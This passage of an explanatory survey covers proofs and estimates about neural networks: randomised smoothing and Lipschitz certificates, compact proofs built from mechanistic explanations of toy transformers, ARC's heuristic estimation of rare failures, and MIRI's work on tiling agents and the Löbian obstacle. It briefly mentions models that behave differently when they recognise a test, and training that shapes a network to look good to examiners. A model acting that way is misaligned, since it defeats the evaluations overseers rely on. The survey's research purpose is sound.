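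To prove this, we look for the base network that would lose the most votes for "dog" when an attacker changes x to x + δ. The change shifts the centre of the noisy copies by δ, so some pictures become more likely to appear as noisy copies and others less likely. How much more or less likely depends only on how far a picture lies from x in the direction of δ, and the pictures furthest in that direction gain the most. The worst-case network therefore labels as "dog" the pictures that gain least, which are all the pictures on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

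The noise along δ is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The "dog" side has probability p, so the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. If δ is shorter than that, x + δ is still on the "dog" side, and so are more than half of its noisy copies. Any other base network with the same p labels at least as many of those copies "dog".

R is also the largest radius that can be proved from σ and p alone, because the network with the flat boundary changes its answer just beyond R. If we also know that the runner-up label has probability q, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is larger than R when the remaining votes are divided among several labels.

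The theorem holds for any base network, so engineers can tune the network by trial and error. A poor choice only makes p and the certified radius smaller. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures because a network trained only on clean ones tends to do badly on noisy copies.

### What the guarantee costs

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so a program has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues first used 100 noisy copies of each picture to guess the most common label, then 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p. They chose a confidence level of 99.9 percent, so for each picture the chance of certifying too large a radius is at most 1 in 1,000. If the true p is 0.9, the lower limit is typically about 0.897, which reduces R from 0.64 to 0.63.

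This guarantee is statistical, but it doesn't depend on later use resembling the trials, because the program draws the noise itself from exactly the distribution in the theorem. The guarantee covers only one picture and those close to it, so every new picture needs its own samples.

Large radii require especially many copies. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the program can establish only that p is at least 0.99993, which limits R to about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise this limit to only about 4.3σ. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds with 100,000 copies on a graphics card of the time. A vote without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, although the program gave no answer for 12 percent of pictures because the vote was too close.

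The noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier had 67 percent ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and 49 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 0.5, it had 57 percent ordinary accuracy and 37 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 1. With σ = 1, it had 44 percent ordinary accuracy and 12 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 3. An undefended network that Athalye and colleagues used had 78 percent ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' results were still a large step forward in 2019, when no other kind of certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet pictures.

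### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Many newer versions of smoothing first clean up the noisy copies with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports accuracy two percentage points above that of a leading 2023 method at a radius of zero, and a smaller advantage at larger radii. The test used 250 ImageNet pictures, so two points amount to five pictures.

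*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7 percent on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, which is 2.1 points above the best method it was compared with, and 44.3 percent on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75. There is no single record, because papers use different radii and compare against different methods. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), for example, reports better results than earlier methods on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, methods that use diffusion models still certify more images than its method, which is 9 to 12 times faster.

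The main alternative uses the network's Lipschitz constant and needs no sampling. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If the two highest scores for a picture differ by m, the label cannot change within a straight-line distance of m/(√2 · L). With L = 1 and scores of 3.0 and 1.6, this distance is about 0.99. The certificate holds with certainty, and calculating it takes only one ordinary run of the network.

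Most ordinary networks have a Lipschitz constant too, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit, which is usually far too high. If each of 20 layers could double a change in its input, the limit would be about a million, even if no real change grew that much. Researchers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1, and train them to produce large differences between the scores.

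Until recently, most of these networks had no more than 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion parameters that kept improving with size. On ImageNet, they raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks. They had to leave out attention, the central component of transformers, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

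*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz methods as the unquestioned leaders in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the setting in the table above. Networks trained so that a separate verifier can check them are still small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), like other recent work, uses seven-layer networks.

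### Whether a small distance means the same picture

The main criticism of these certificates is that the distance between two pictures' pixel values is a poor measure of whether the pictures mean the same thing. A 2025 paper is titled *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values. Raising every value by one step out of 255 moves the picture by a distance of 1.52. Nobody would notice the change, yet the brighter picture lies just outside the radius of 1.5 in the ImageNet result above. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures remain recognisable under more noise, which allows a larger σ and so a larger radius. The distance would still not correspond to what people see.

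A small change to an image can also change its meaning. In a coarse black-and-white scan, a decimal point may be a single pixel, so erasing it moves the image a distance of only 1. A classifier that is robust at this radius would have to give 1.5 and 15 the same label. Brau and colleagues also stress that a certificate shows only that an answer is stable. If a classifier mistakes a dog for a cat and that answer is certified, it provably makes the same mistake on all nearby pictures.

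Measured robustness has the same problem. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network labelled 74.4 percent correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones labelled between 22.0 and 38.8 percent correctly. However, adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

Defenders of the certificates can reply that a narrow claim is useful if it is exact. A classifier is unreliable if an invisible change to an image can alter its answer, so ruling out some of these failures is worthwhile even if others remain. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a measured robustness figure may fall when someone finds a better attack. Croce and colleagues add that work on small pixel changes has proved useful elsewhere, for example in making networks easier to interpret.

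An exact claim can also serve as a step in other proofs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing gives guarantees for averages of any bounded function, so it isn't limited to labels. Certificates can cover several stages of a system. Suppose a camera's software never more than doubles the distance between two pictures, and the classifier's label is certified to stay the same for any change of less than 0.64 to the software's output. Then no change of less than 0.32 to the raw picture can alter the label. But a sticker on a road sign that turns 100 colour values from black to white is a change of 10, far above the proof's limit of 0.32.

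## Proofs and mechanistic estimates for small trained networks

The verifiers that proved properties of the aircraft networks use a network's parameters but no knowledge of how the network works. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs. Understanding how a network works might make it possible to prove more about it, or to prove the same things with less effort. Researchers have tried to use such understanding in proofs about networks so small that people can understand them almost completely.

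### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks differ only in the random numbers used in training. There are only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can run a network on all of them. This brute-force check proves the network's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent across the 151 networks.

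Brute force takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network. Adding a fifth number to each input would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word prompts, too many for anyone to check.

Gross and colleagues therefore looked for shorter proofs of a weaker statement, that a network is right on at least a certain share of all inputs. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a program returns a valid lower bound on accuracy whatever the network's parameters are. The second is the record of running that program on one network. This record makes up most of the proof, so a faster program means a shorter proof. The options range from brute force to the trivial statement that accuracy is at least 0 percent, which requires no computation.

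### How knowing the mechanism shortens the proof

A transformer's attention gives each input number a weight, and the network adds up the numbers' contributions in proportion to these weights, which sum to 1. In the trained networks, the weight is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. For the input 12, 50, 49, 45, the 50 gets about 77 percent of the weight, the 49 gets 22 percent, and the other two get almost nothing. Each number mainly raises its own score as the answer, so the network answers 50. The order of the numbers and a direct connection from the last number to the answer have little effect.

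One family of shortcuts works because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 50 and the last is 30. If the network is right whenever the remaining places hold only 50s and 20s, and also whenever they hold only 50s and 10s, then it is right when they hold a mixture of all three. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. There are about 179,000 of these if we ignore order. The proof assumes the worst order for each and reuses intermediate results. It takes about 34 million operations, some four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 percent on average.

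Even shorter proofs need to use more of the explanation. The attention scores form a table of 64 by 64 entries, one for each pair of a last number and a number receiving attention. In the table's strongest pattern, larger numbers get more attention whatever the last number is. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. A proof can calculate its effect exactly and put an upper limit on the effect of everything else, which takes little computation.

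Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of which were variations on these shorter proofs. The table gives averages over the 151 networks. The number of different symbols, v, is 64.

| Proof | Growth with v | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Brute force | v⁵ | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | v³ | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof using the attention pattern | v² | 2 million | 70.2% |
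| The same without the averaging trick | v² | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick helps when two parts of a network depend on the same quantity. Suppose the first part adds 0 to the correct answer's lead if y = 0 and 10 if y = 1. The second part adds 10 if y = 0 and 0 if y = 1, give or take 1. The lead is always at least 9. But if we take the worst case of each part separately, we get 0 + (−1) = −1, because we assume y = 0 in the first part and y = 1 in the second. The trick moves the second part's average for each y over to the first part, which then always adds 10. The second part then adds at least −1, so the bound is 10 − 1 = 9, the true minimum. To decide where to apply the trick, Gross and colleagues had to know which parts of the network vary with which inputs.

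The experiments support the link between understanding and proof. Proofs that used more of the explanation tended to be shorter, and among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that followed the explanation more closely. The researchers also failed to shorten the part of the proof about copying, and think this is partly because they don't understand how the network's matrices produce the copying.

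### Why small residues add up

No explanation fits a trained network exactly. Small leftovers with no apparent structure always remain after accounting for the attention pattern and the copying. Suppose the correct answer leads by 0.5 and the explanation omits 100 terms, each of which raises or lowers the lead by 0.01. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 0.1, which is too small to change the answer. But a proof has to allow for all 100 terms lowering the lead, a total shift of 1 that would change the answer, unless it can rule this out.

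Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention table separately. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound on accuracy was worthless. Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but the simplification was meant to avoid that computation.

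They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up. This would be a serious obstacle in large networks, where errors can pass through many layers. The networks they studied had only one attention layer and no ReLUs.

### Modular addition and rearrangements

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a network with 512 ReLUs that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Averaging two points on the circle gives the direction halfway between them, and doubling that direction's angle gives the angle of the sum. Researchers had confirmed that the ReLUs double the angle only by trying every input, and nobody had explained how they do it.

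Yip and colleagues found that the ReLUs approximate an integral. If s is the halfway angle, c a possible answer and k the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle, then

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(2s − kc),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when kc equals 2s, which is the angle of the correct sum. Each ReLU supplies one narrow rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under the curve.

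This explanation makes it possible to bound the error without trying every input, because the curve is never steep enough to get far from the top of a narrow rectangle. The network uses four circles with different spacings, and the proved bounds on their relative error range from 48 to 70 percent, while the actual errors are 3 to 5 percent. The bounds are so loose because Yip and colleagues had no quick way to account for overlaps between rectangles in one place partly cancelling gaps in another. The bounds cover how closely the ReLUs follow the integral, not how often the network gives the right answer.

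Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on accuracy in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so a network has 14,400 possible inputs. For each trained network, a program builds an idealised version that exactly follows the explanation of how the network works. Because the idealised network is symmetrical, checking it on one input shows whether it is right on all of them. The program then calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 3 in the idealised network and the difference can reduce this lead by at most 2, the real network is also right.

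For 45 of 100 networks, this method proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent in about a third of the time brute force takes. It proved nothing for about half of the networks. The researchers inspected those networks and found that many didn't work the way the explanation described. An earlier published explanation produced no useful bound for any of the 100. Experiments that changed parts of a network had not exposed the gaps in that earlier explanation, and they gave similar results even on a network for which the explanation could not be true.

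A failed proof is therefore a sign that an explanation may be incomplete, but it doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a proof takes judgement, and that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate any explanation of a network's mechanism, because a good explanation should lead to tight bounds that are quick to prove.

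All these proofs took a lot of human work on tiny networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) names writing proofs by hand as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. Part of the work can be automated. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use network verifiers to find *circuits*, small sets of a network's components that are responsible for a particular behaviour. The verifiers can prove that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous range of inputs. This shows which components matter within that range, but not how the network behaves elsewhere.

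### Assuming independence until there is a reason not to

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, helped fund Gross and colleagues' work but doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the standard of proof is too strict, because a proof must limit every possible interaction between a network's parts, including accidental ones. Proving that something has no pattern is also very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to expect otherwise.

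ARC wants to replace the proof with a best guess that anyone can revise by pointing out a pattern. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) bases such guesses on the rule that when we know the probabilities of two events but not how they are related, we multiply those probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen.

Their main example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. Near one million, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true for about 1 number in 191. But they are not independent. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter, because the chance that neither number is divisible by 3 is 1/3, rather than the 4/9 that independence would give.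 After similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes, the estimate is about 1 in 145.

The same rule can fail completely. For x and x + 1, its first estimate is also 1 in 191, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Nothing in the calculation itself shows that the estimate is wrong.

A small logic circuit shows how this applies to a computation. Toss three coins, x, y and z, and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Let A be 1 if x and y are both 1, and let B be 1 if y and z are both 1. The circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1. Each of them is 1 with probability 1/4, so the presumption of independence gives

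2 · (1/4) · (3/4) = 3/8.

But A and B both depend on y. If y is 0, both are 0 and so is the output. If y is 1, A equals x and B equals z, and these differ half the time. The corrected estimate is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, which is exact in this case.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, a *heuristic estimator*, that takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which can return "don't know", it must always give a number. They list six properties it should have, including respecting proofs, ignoring irrelevant arguments, and giving the same answer when an argument is repeated. They knew of no estimator with all six.

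A correct argument could make even an ideal estimator less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1 and we estimate their sum as 0. If somebody proves that A is 1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the old estimate was closer. Someone could deliberately make the estimate worse by choosing which true facts to present. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

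ARC has applied this approach to one of the networks that find the largest of four numbers. The calculation roughly follows the 95.3 percent proof but estimates the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case. The resulting estimate is much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are, but it is not guaranteed, because somebody may still find a pattern in the leftover errors that changes it.

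ARC also proposes a measure of how good an explanation is, called *surprise accounting*. Its example is a circuit with eight inputs that outputs "true" in all 256 cases. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses that all come up heads, or 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit and makes each "true" less surprising, so the explanation and the remaining surprise total about 107 bits. A full explanation, that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. The bits used by the explanation correspond to the length of a proof, and the remaining surprise corresponds to how loose the bound is.

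### The average output of a random network

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, ARC researchers Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reported a case in which this kind of reasoning beats testing. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer. The parameters are random, as they are before training, and each input is drawn at random from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network, given its parameters.

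The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. With N samples, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. The alternative is to calculate how each layer transforms the distribution of its inputs. For a single ReLU whose input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 100 samples would typically miss this by about 0.06.

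In a whole network, the units' values are related in complicated ways, so the method has to summarise them. It uses *cumulants*, a series of statistics that begins with the means, then the variances and covariances. The higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The method starts with the known cumulants of the input and updates them layer by layer. It tracks cumulants up to some order K and mostly treats the higher ones as zero, which is how it applies the presumption of independence. A larger K usually gives a better estimate in a wide network but takes much more computation.

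Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and n units per layer, their best method reaches an average squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so the method's advantage grows in proportion to n, as long as the permitted error is small enough. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't establish how wide a network must be for the method to be faster than sampling. It also assumes polynomial activations instead of ReLUs, and it bounds only the average error over random networks, so the error on a particular network can be larger.

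The experiments did use ReLUs, in networks with up to 256 units per layer. To find the true averages, the researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. With 256 units per layer and the same number of arithmetic operations, the method's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling when it followed cumulants up to order 4. According to the theory, it would do better than sampling again in a wider network.

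These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. In the current program, operations that make up a small part of the count take most of the running time, though the researchers think better programming could fix this.

Theory guided the design of this method more than it usually does in deep learning. The error analysis showed that a simpler version would go wrong when the same unit appears more than once in a cumulant, so the researchers added two corrections. Without them, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, which the analysis had predicted.

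### Failures too rare for sampling

Suppose a system fails exactly when 40 conditions all hold, each with probability 1/2. If we treat the conditions as independent, the estimated chance of failure is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. This is too small to measure by running the system, but easy to calculate by multiplying the probabilities. If two of the conditions turn out to always agree, the estimate doubles to 2⁻³⁹.

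An estimate of a very small risk can be far too low if the search for reasons why the causes of failure might occur together misses one. If all 40 conditions depended on the same hidden coin toss, the true probability would be 1/2, and the first estimate would be too low by a factor of 550 billion.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on rare events in random networks with four hidden layers. They estimated how often a unit's value exceeds a threshold and compared the results with sampling 5,695 inputs, which takes a similar amount of computation. Once an event is rarer than about 1 in 5,695, such a sample usually contains no examples, and sampling does worse on average than always guessing zero. The new method's typical error was less than 30 percent of the true probability even for events 100 times rarer than that, or about two in a million. It outperformed sampling and three other methods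 until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

ARC hopes to use such estimates in training. A disastrous but very rare failure may never come up in ordinary training, so the network never learns to avoid it. If the training loss included a calculated probability of that failure, training could make the failure less likely without producing it. This might also help with models that behave differently when they recognise a test, since the calculation doesn't rely on observing the model's behaviour.

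As a first trial, Wu and colleagues trained a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random one with 16, using only calculated errors. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with samples. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as training made the network less random.

### From random networks to trained ones

The most serious objection is that an estimator that works for almost all random networks may fail on the trained networks that people want to check. It is reasonable to assume that the parameters of a random network have no hidden pattern, but training gives them patterns, and those patterns make the network useful or dangerous.

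Wu and colleagues accept this. They propose to treat a trained network's parameters as a structured part plus a random part and to use their methods on the random part, but the structure still has to be found. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal view, proposes to record the structure as it forms during training. One reason is that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a finished network were scrambled in this way, inspecting it would not reveal how it works, but a record of its training might.

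So far this is only a plan. The same author writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it in an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

ARC's broader conjecture is that some calculation from a system's workings can always match sampling, given enough information about how the system came about. If this is true, one could in principle estimate how often one chess network beats another without playing any games. Stockfish's developers need tens or hundreds of thousands of games for such an estimate. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. Even for random networks, they don't know whether calculation can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or when the layers are narrow and the required precision is very high.

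Another difficulty is that the theorem assumes inputs from a known normal distribution, while no formula describes what people will type into a chatbot. ARC proposes learning about the inputs from samples while still analysing the network by calculation. It argues that nothing has shaped the world's data to deceive examiners, while training may have shaped the network to look good to them. This seems reasonable for ordinary users, but less so for attackers, who choose their inputs to cause failures. Distribution shift can also make the estimate wrong, as it can with a test.

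Finally, a program can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe until somebody defines mathematically what counts as one. For the random networks, it was enough to ask whether a number exceeded 3. According to ARC's overview, deciding what to aim for is the most neglected part of ARC's programme, and methods for doing so are unlikely to be testable for years.

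## An agent that must prove its successor safe

The proofs and estimates so far concern systems that stay the same. If an AI system can rewrite its own code or build another system to take over its work, someone also has to show that the new version or successor will be safe. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. They found that the simplest version of this agent can't approve a successor that works the same way, even if the successor is an exact copy.

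The draft paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls agents that approve similar successors *tiling* agents, because the design repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. According to the draft's announcement, the work was refined at two MIRI workshops, the first with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano.

### What the agent has to prove

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant. It takes an action b only if it finds a proof of safe(b), the statement that b will not release toxic gas. Its proofs use a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The agent wants to hand the plant over to a faster successor, which will also act only on proofs in T.

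Handing over is itself an action, so the agent needs a proof that it is safe. It can't go through the successor's future actions one by one, because the point of building a better successor is that it will find plans and proofs that the agent hasn't found. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, attribute to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff the *Vingean principle*, which requires a theory of such trust to allow for successors whose actions the agent can't predict. The agent therefore has to argue in general terms:

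1. The successor will take an action b only if safe(b) has a proof in T.
2. If safe(b) has a proof in T, then safe(b) is true.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The first step follows from the successor's code. The second is harder, because the agent has to prove it within T, and for actions it hasn't yet proved safe.

### Löb's theorem

Let □S stand for "S has a proof in T". A proof is a finite string of symbols, and arithmetic can describe such strings, so T can express □S. In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if □S → S has a proof in T, then S has a proof in T. So T can prove that any proof it has of S is correct only if it can prove S anyway.

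Löb's argument uses three facts about T:

- If S has a proof in T, then □S has one too, because T can check the proof of S line by line.
- T can prove the general version of this, □S → □□S.
- T can prove that if X → Y and X both have proofs, then so does Y.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Kurt Gödel's method for constructing such sentences gives a sentence L that is provably equivalent to □L → S, or "if L has a proof in T, then S". Now assume that □S → S has a proof in T. The following steps can all be carried out within T:

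1. Suppose L has a proof. Then □L → S has one too, because it is equivalent to L.
2. By the second fact, □L also has a proof.
3. By the third fact, we can combine these to get a proof of S. This shows that □L → □S.
4. Together with the assumption □S → S, this gives □L → S.
5. But □L → S is equivalent to L, so we have just proved L.
6. By the first fact, □L now has a proof, and step 4 then gives S.

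If S is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □S → S means that T never proves 0 = 1, or in other words, that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

Suppose the agent in the chemical plant could prove the second step of its argument for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove safe(b) for every b, including opening all the gas tanks. If T proves only true statements, it can therefore prove the second step only for actions that the agent can already prove safe. This is the *Löbian obstacle*, and it arises even if nothing is wrong with the successor.

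### Trust that runs out

An agent can avoid this obstacle by using a stronger proof system than its successor's. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ with extra axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, because the second step of the argument is now an axiom. But that successor can't approve another that also uses T₀.

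An agent that starts with T₁₀₀₀ can therefore have 1,000 generations of successors, each able to prove a little less than the one before. If it rewrites itself once a day, it has to stop after less than three years. A system that trusts every T_n doesn't solve the problem either, because its successor has to use some particular T_n, which allows only n more generations. Mathematicians can extend the list with infinite ordinal numbers, but every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

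Too much trust causes a different problem, known as the procrastination paradox. Suppose designers found a way for each agent to trust its successor's proofs completely, and the agents' goal is for one of them to eventually press a button. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or prove that a later agent will, so it can safely leave the button alone today. Every later agent reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

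Benya Fallenstein of MIRI developed a method called *parametric polymorphism* that avoids both problems for some goals. The agent proves that the plant will be safe for the next κ steps, without specifying the number κ, instead of proving that it will always be safe. Its proof system includes an extra rule: if κ is at least 1 and the system proves some statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1. Ordinary induction shows that this rule is correct for every whole number.

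A successor that takes over after one step will act only on proofs of safety for κ steps. The extra rule lets the agent conclude that the successor will be safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the agent's own step gives κ steps, which is what it had to prove. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The successor uses the same proof system, so the chain can go on forever. The method also prevents procrastination, because a proof that somebody will press the button within κ steps has to cover κ = 0, which means pressing it now.

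The online discussion *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* confirms that such an agent can always tile. It also describes the limits of the agents in these results. The first were *satisficers*, which accept any action they can prove good enough. The next were *meliorizers*, which have a fallback plan and switch only to a better one. Neither looks for the best available action, and meliorizers can run into problems of their own.

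### Using probabilities instead of proofs

An agent in the real world has to rely on probabilities for most of its decisions, and in 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The theorem's proof uses the fact that if X → Y and X both have proofs, then Y has one too. This fact no longer holds if we replace "has a proof" with "has a probability above 99 percent". If X → Y and X both have probabilities above 99 percent, we can be sure only that Y has a probability above 98 percent.

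The same year, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proved that a system can have almost exact knowledge of its own probabilities. Whenever the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers a and b, the system is certain that it does. This is surprising because a sentence can refer to its own probability, as G does: "the probability of G is less than 50 percent". If G's probability were below 50 percent, the system would be certain of this and would give G a probability of 100 percent. If it were above 50 percent, the system would be certain that G is false and would give it a probability of 0 percent. The only consistent value is exactly 50 percent, and the system can't be certain which side of 50 percent it lies on.

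Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that no consistent system of this kind can define truth for its own sentences. In the 2013 conversation published by MIRI, Yudkowsky said that Christiano interpreted the new result to mean that this impossibility "is an artifact of demanding infinite precision". The new proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to calculate them, and it doesn't include a design for an agent that trusts its successors.

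*Logical induction*, published by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has proved or refuted yet. The algorithm simulates a market in which traders buy and sell shares that pay one dollar if a statement is true, and it uses the share price as the statement's probability. It sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the share price for a provable statement stayed at 60 cents, a trader could keep buying shares at a profit, so the price has to approach one dollar.

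A logical inductor also learns to trust itself. If it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 percent, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90 percent or more. This resembles the trust an agent needs in its successor. But the theorem only covers what happens in the long run, with no bound on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

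*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) treats uncertainty about mathematics and trust in successors as separate problems, and logical induction mainly addresses the first. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) places such problems in a broader setting. Traditional models of rational action put the agent outside its environment, but a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world.

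Demski and colleagues took up Armstrong's suggestion in 2025 and proved tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. Their agents use *updateless decision theory*, which chooses the response that an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in. The first agent chooses its entire policy, covering every possible situation, in a single calculation. The theorem assumes that only behaviour affects results, so the results cannot depend on, for example, the programming language an agent is written in. Every policy in which the agent rewrites itself then has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without rewriting. Both have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

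This is easy to prove because the agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decision to trust. The second theorem is about an agent that chooses each action separately, which is more realistic but can lead to coordination problems. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and can't remember its first choice the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it chooses red on the other occasion, the expected value of red is $4 and of green $2, so it chooses red, even though choosing green both times would earn more. The theorem has to assume that such problems don't arise. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since it means assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

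They call their results sketches and say that tiling theorems are far from yielding significant practical advice. The probabilities in the theorems are the agent's own beliefs. An agent that does not want to change itself can still be mistaken about the world or have a goal that people would object to.

### How much the obstacle matters

Yudkowsky didn't think the Löbian obstacle was a large barrier to AI. In the 2013 conversation, he said he valued it because it was "crisp enough" for people to start working on how a system can reason about itself, and it was extremely hard to find parts of the wider problem that other people could work on. He thought the obstacle might have a very simple solution, or might never arise in a successful theory of AI. If the work revealed nothing about such reasoning, he said, that would be "kind of sad but still plausible".

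Jacob Steinhardt, one of MIRI's critics in that conversation, had heard Yudkowsky call it "not a big obstacle" several times. He thought Yudkowsky meant that it was a minor obstacle MIRI expected to overcome, not that it might be no obstacle at all. Yudkowsky was puzzled that the distinction was so hard to communicate.

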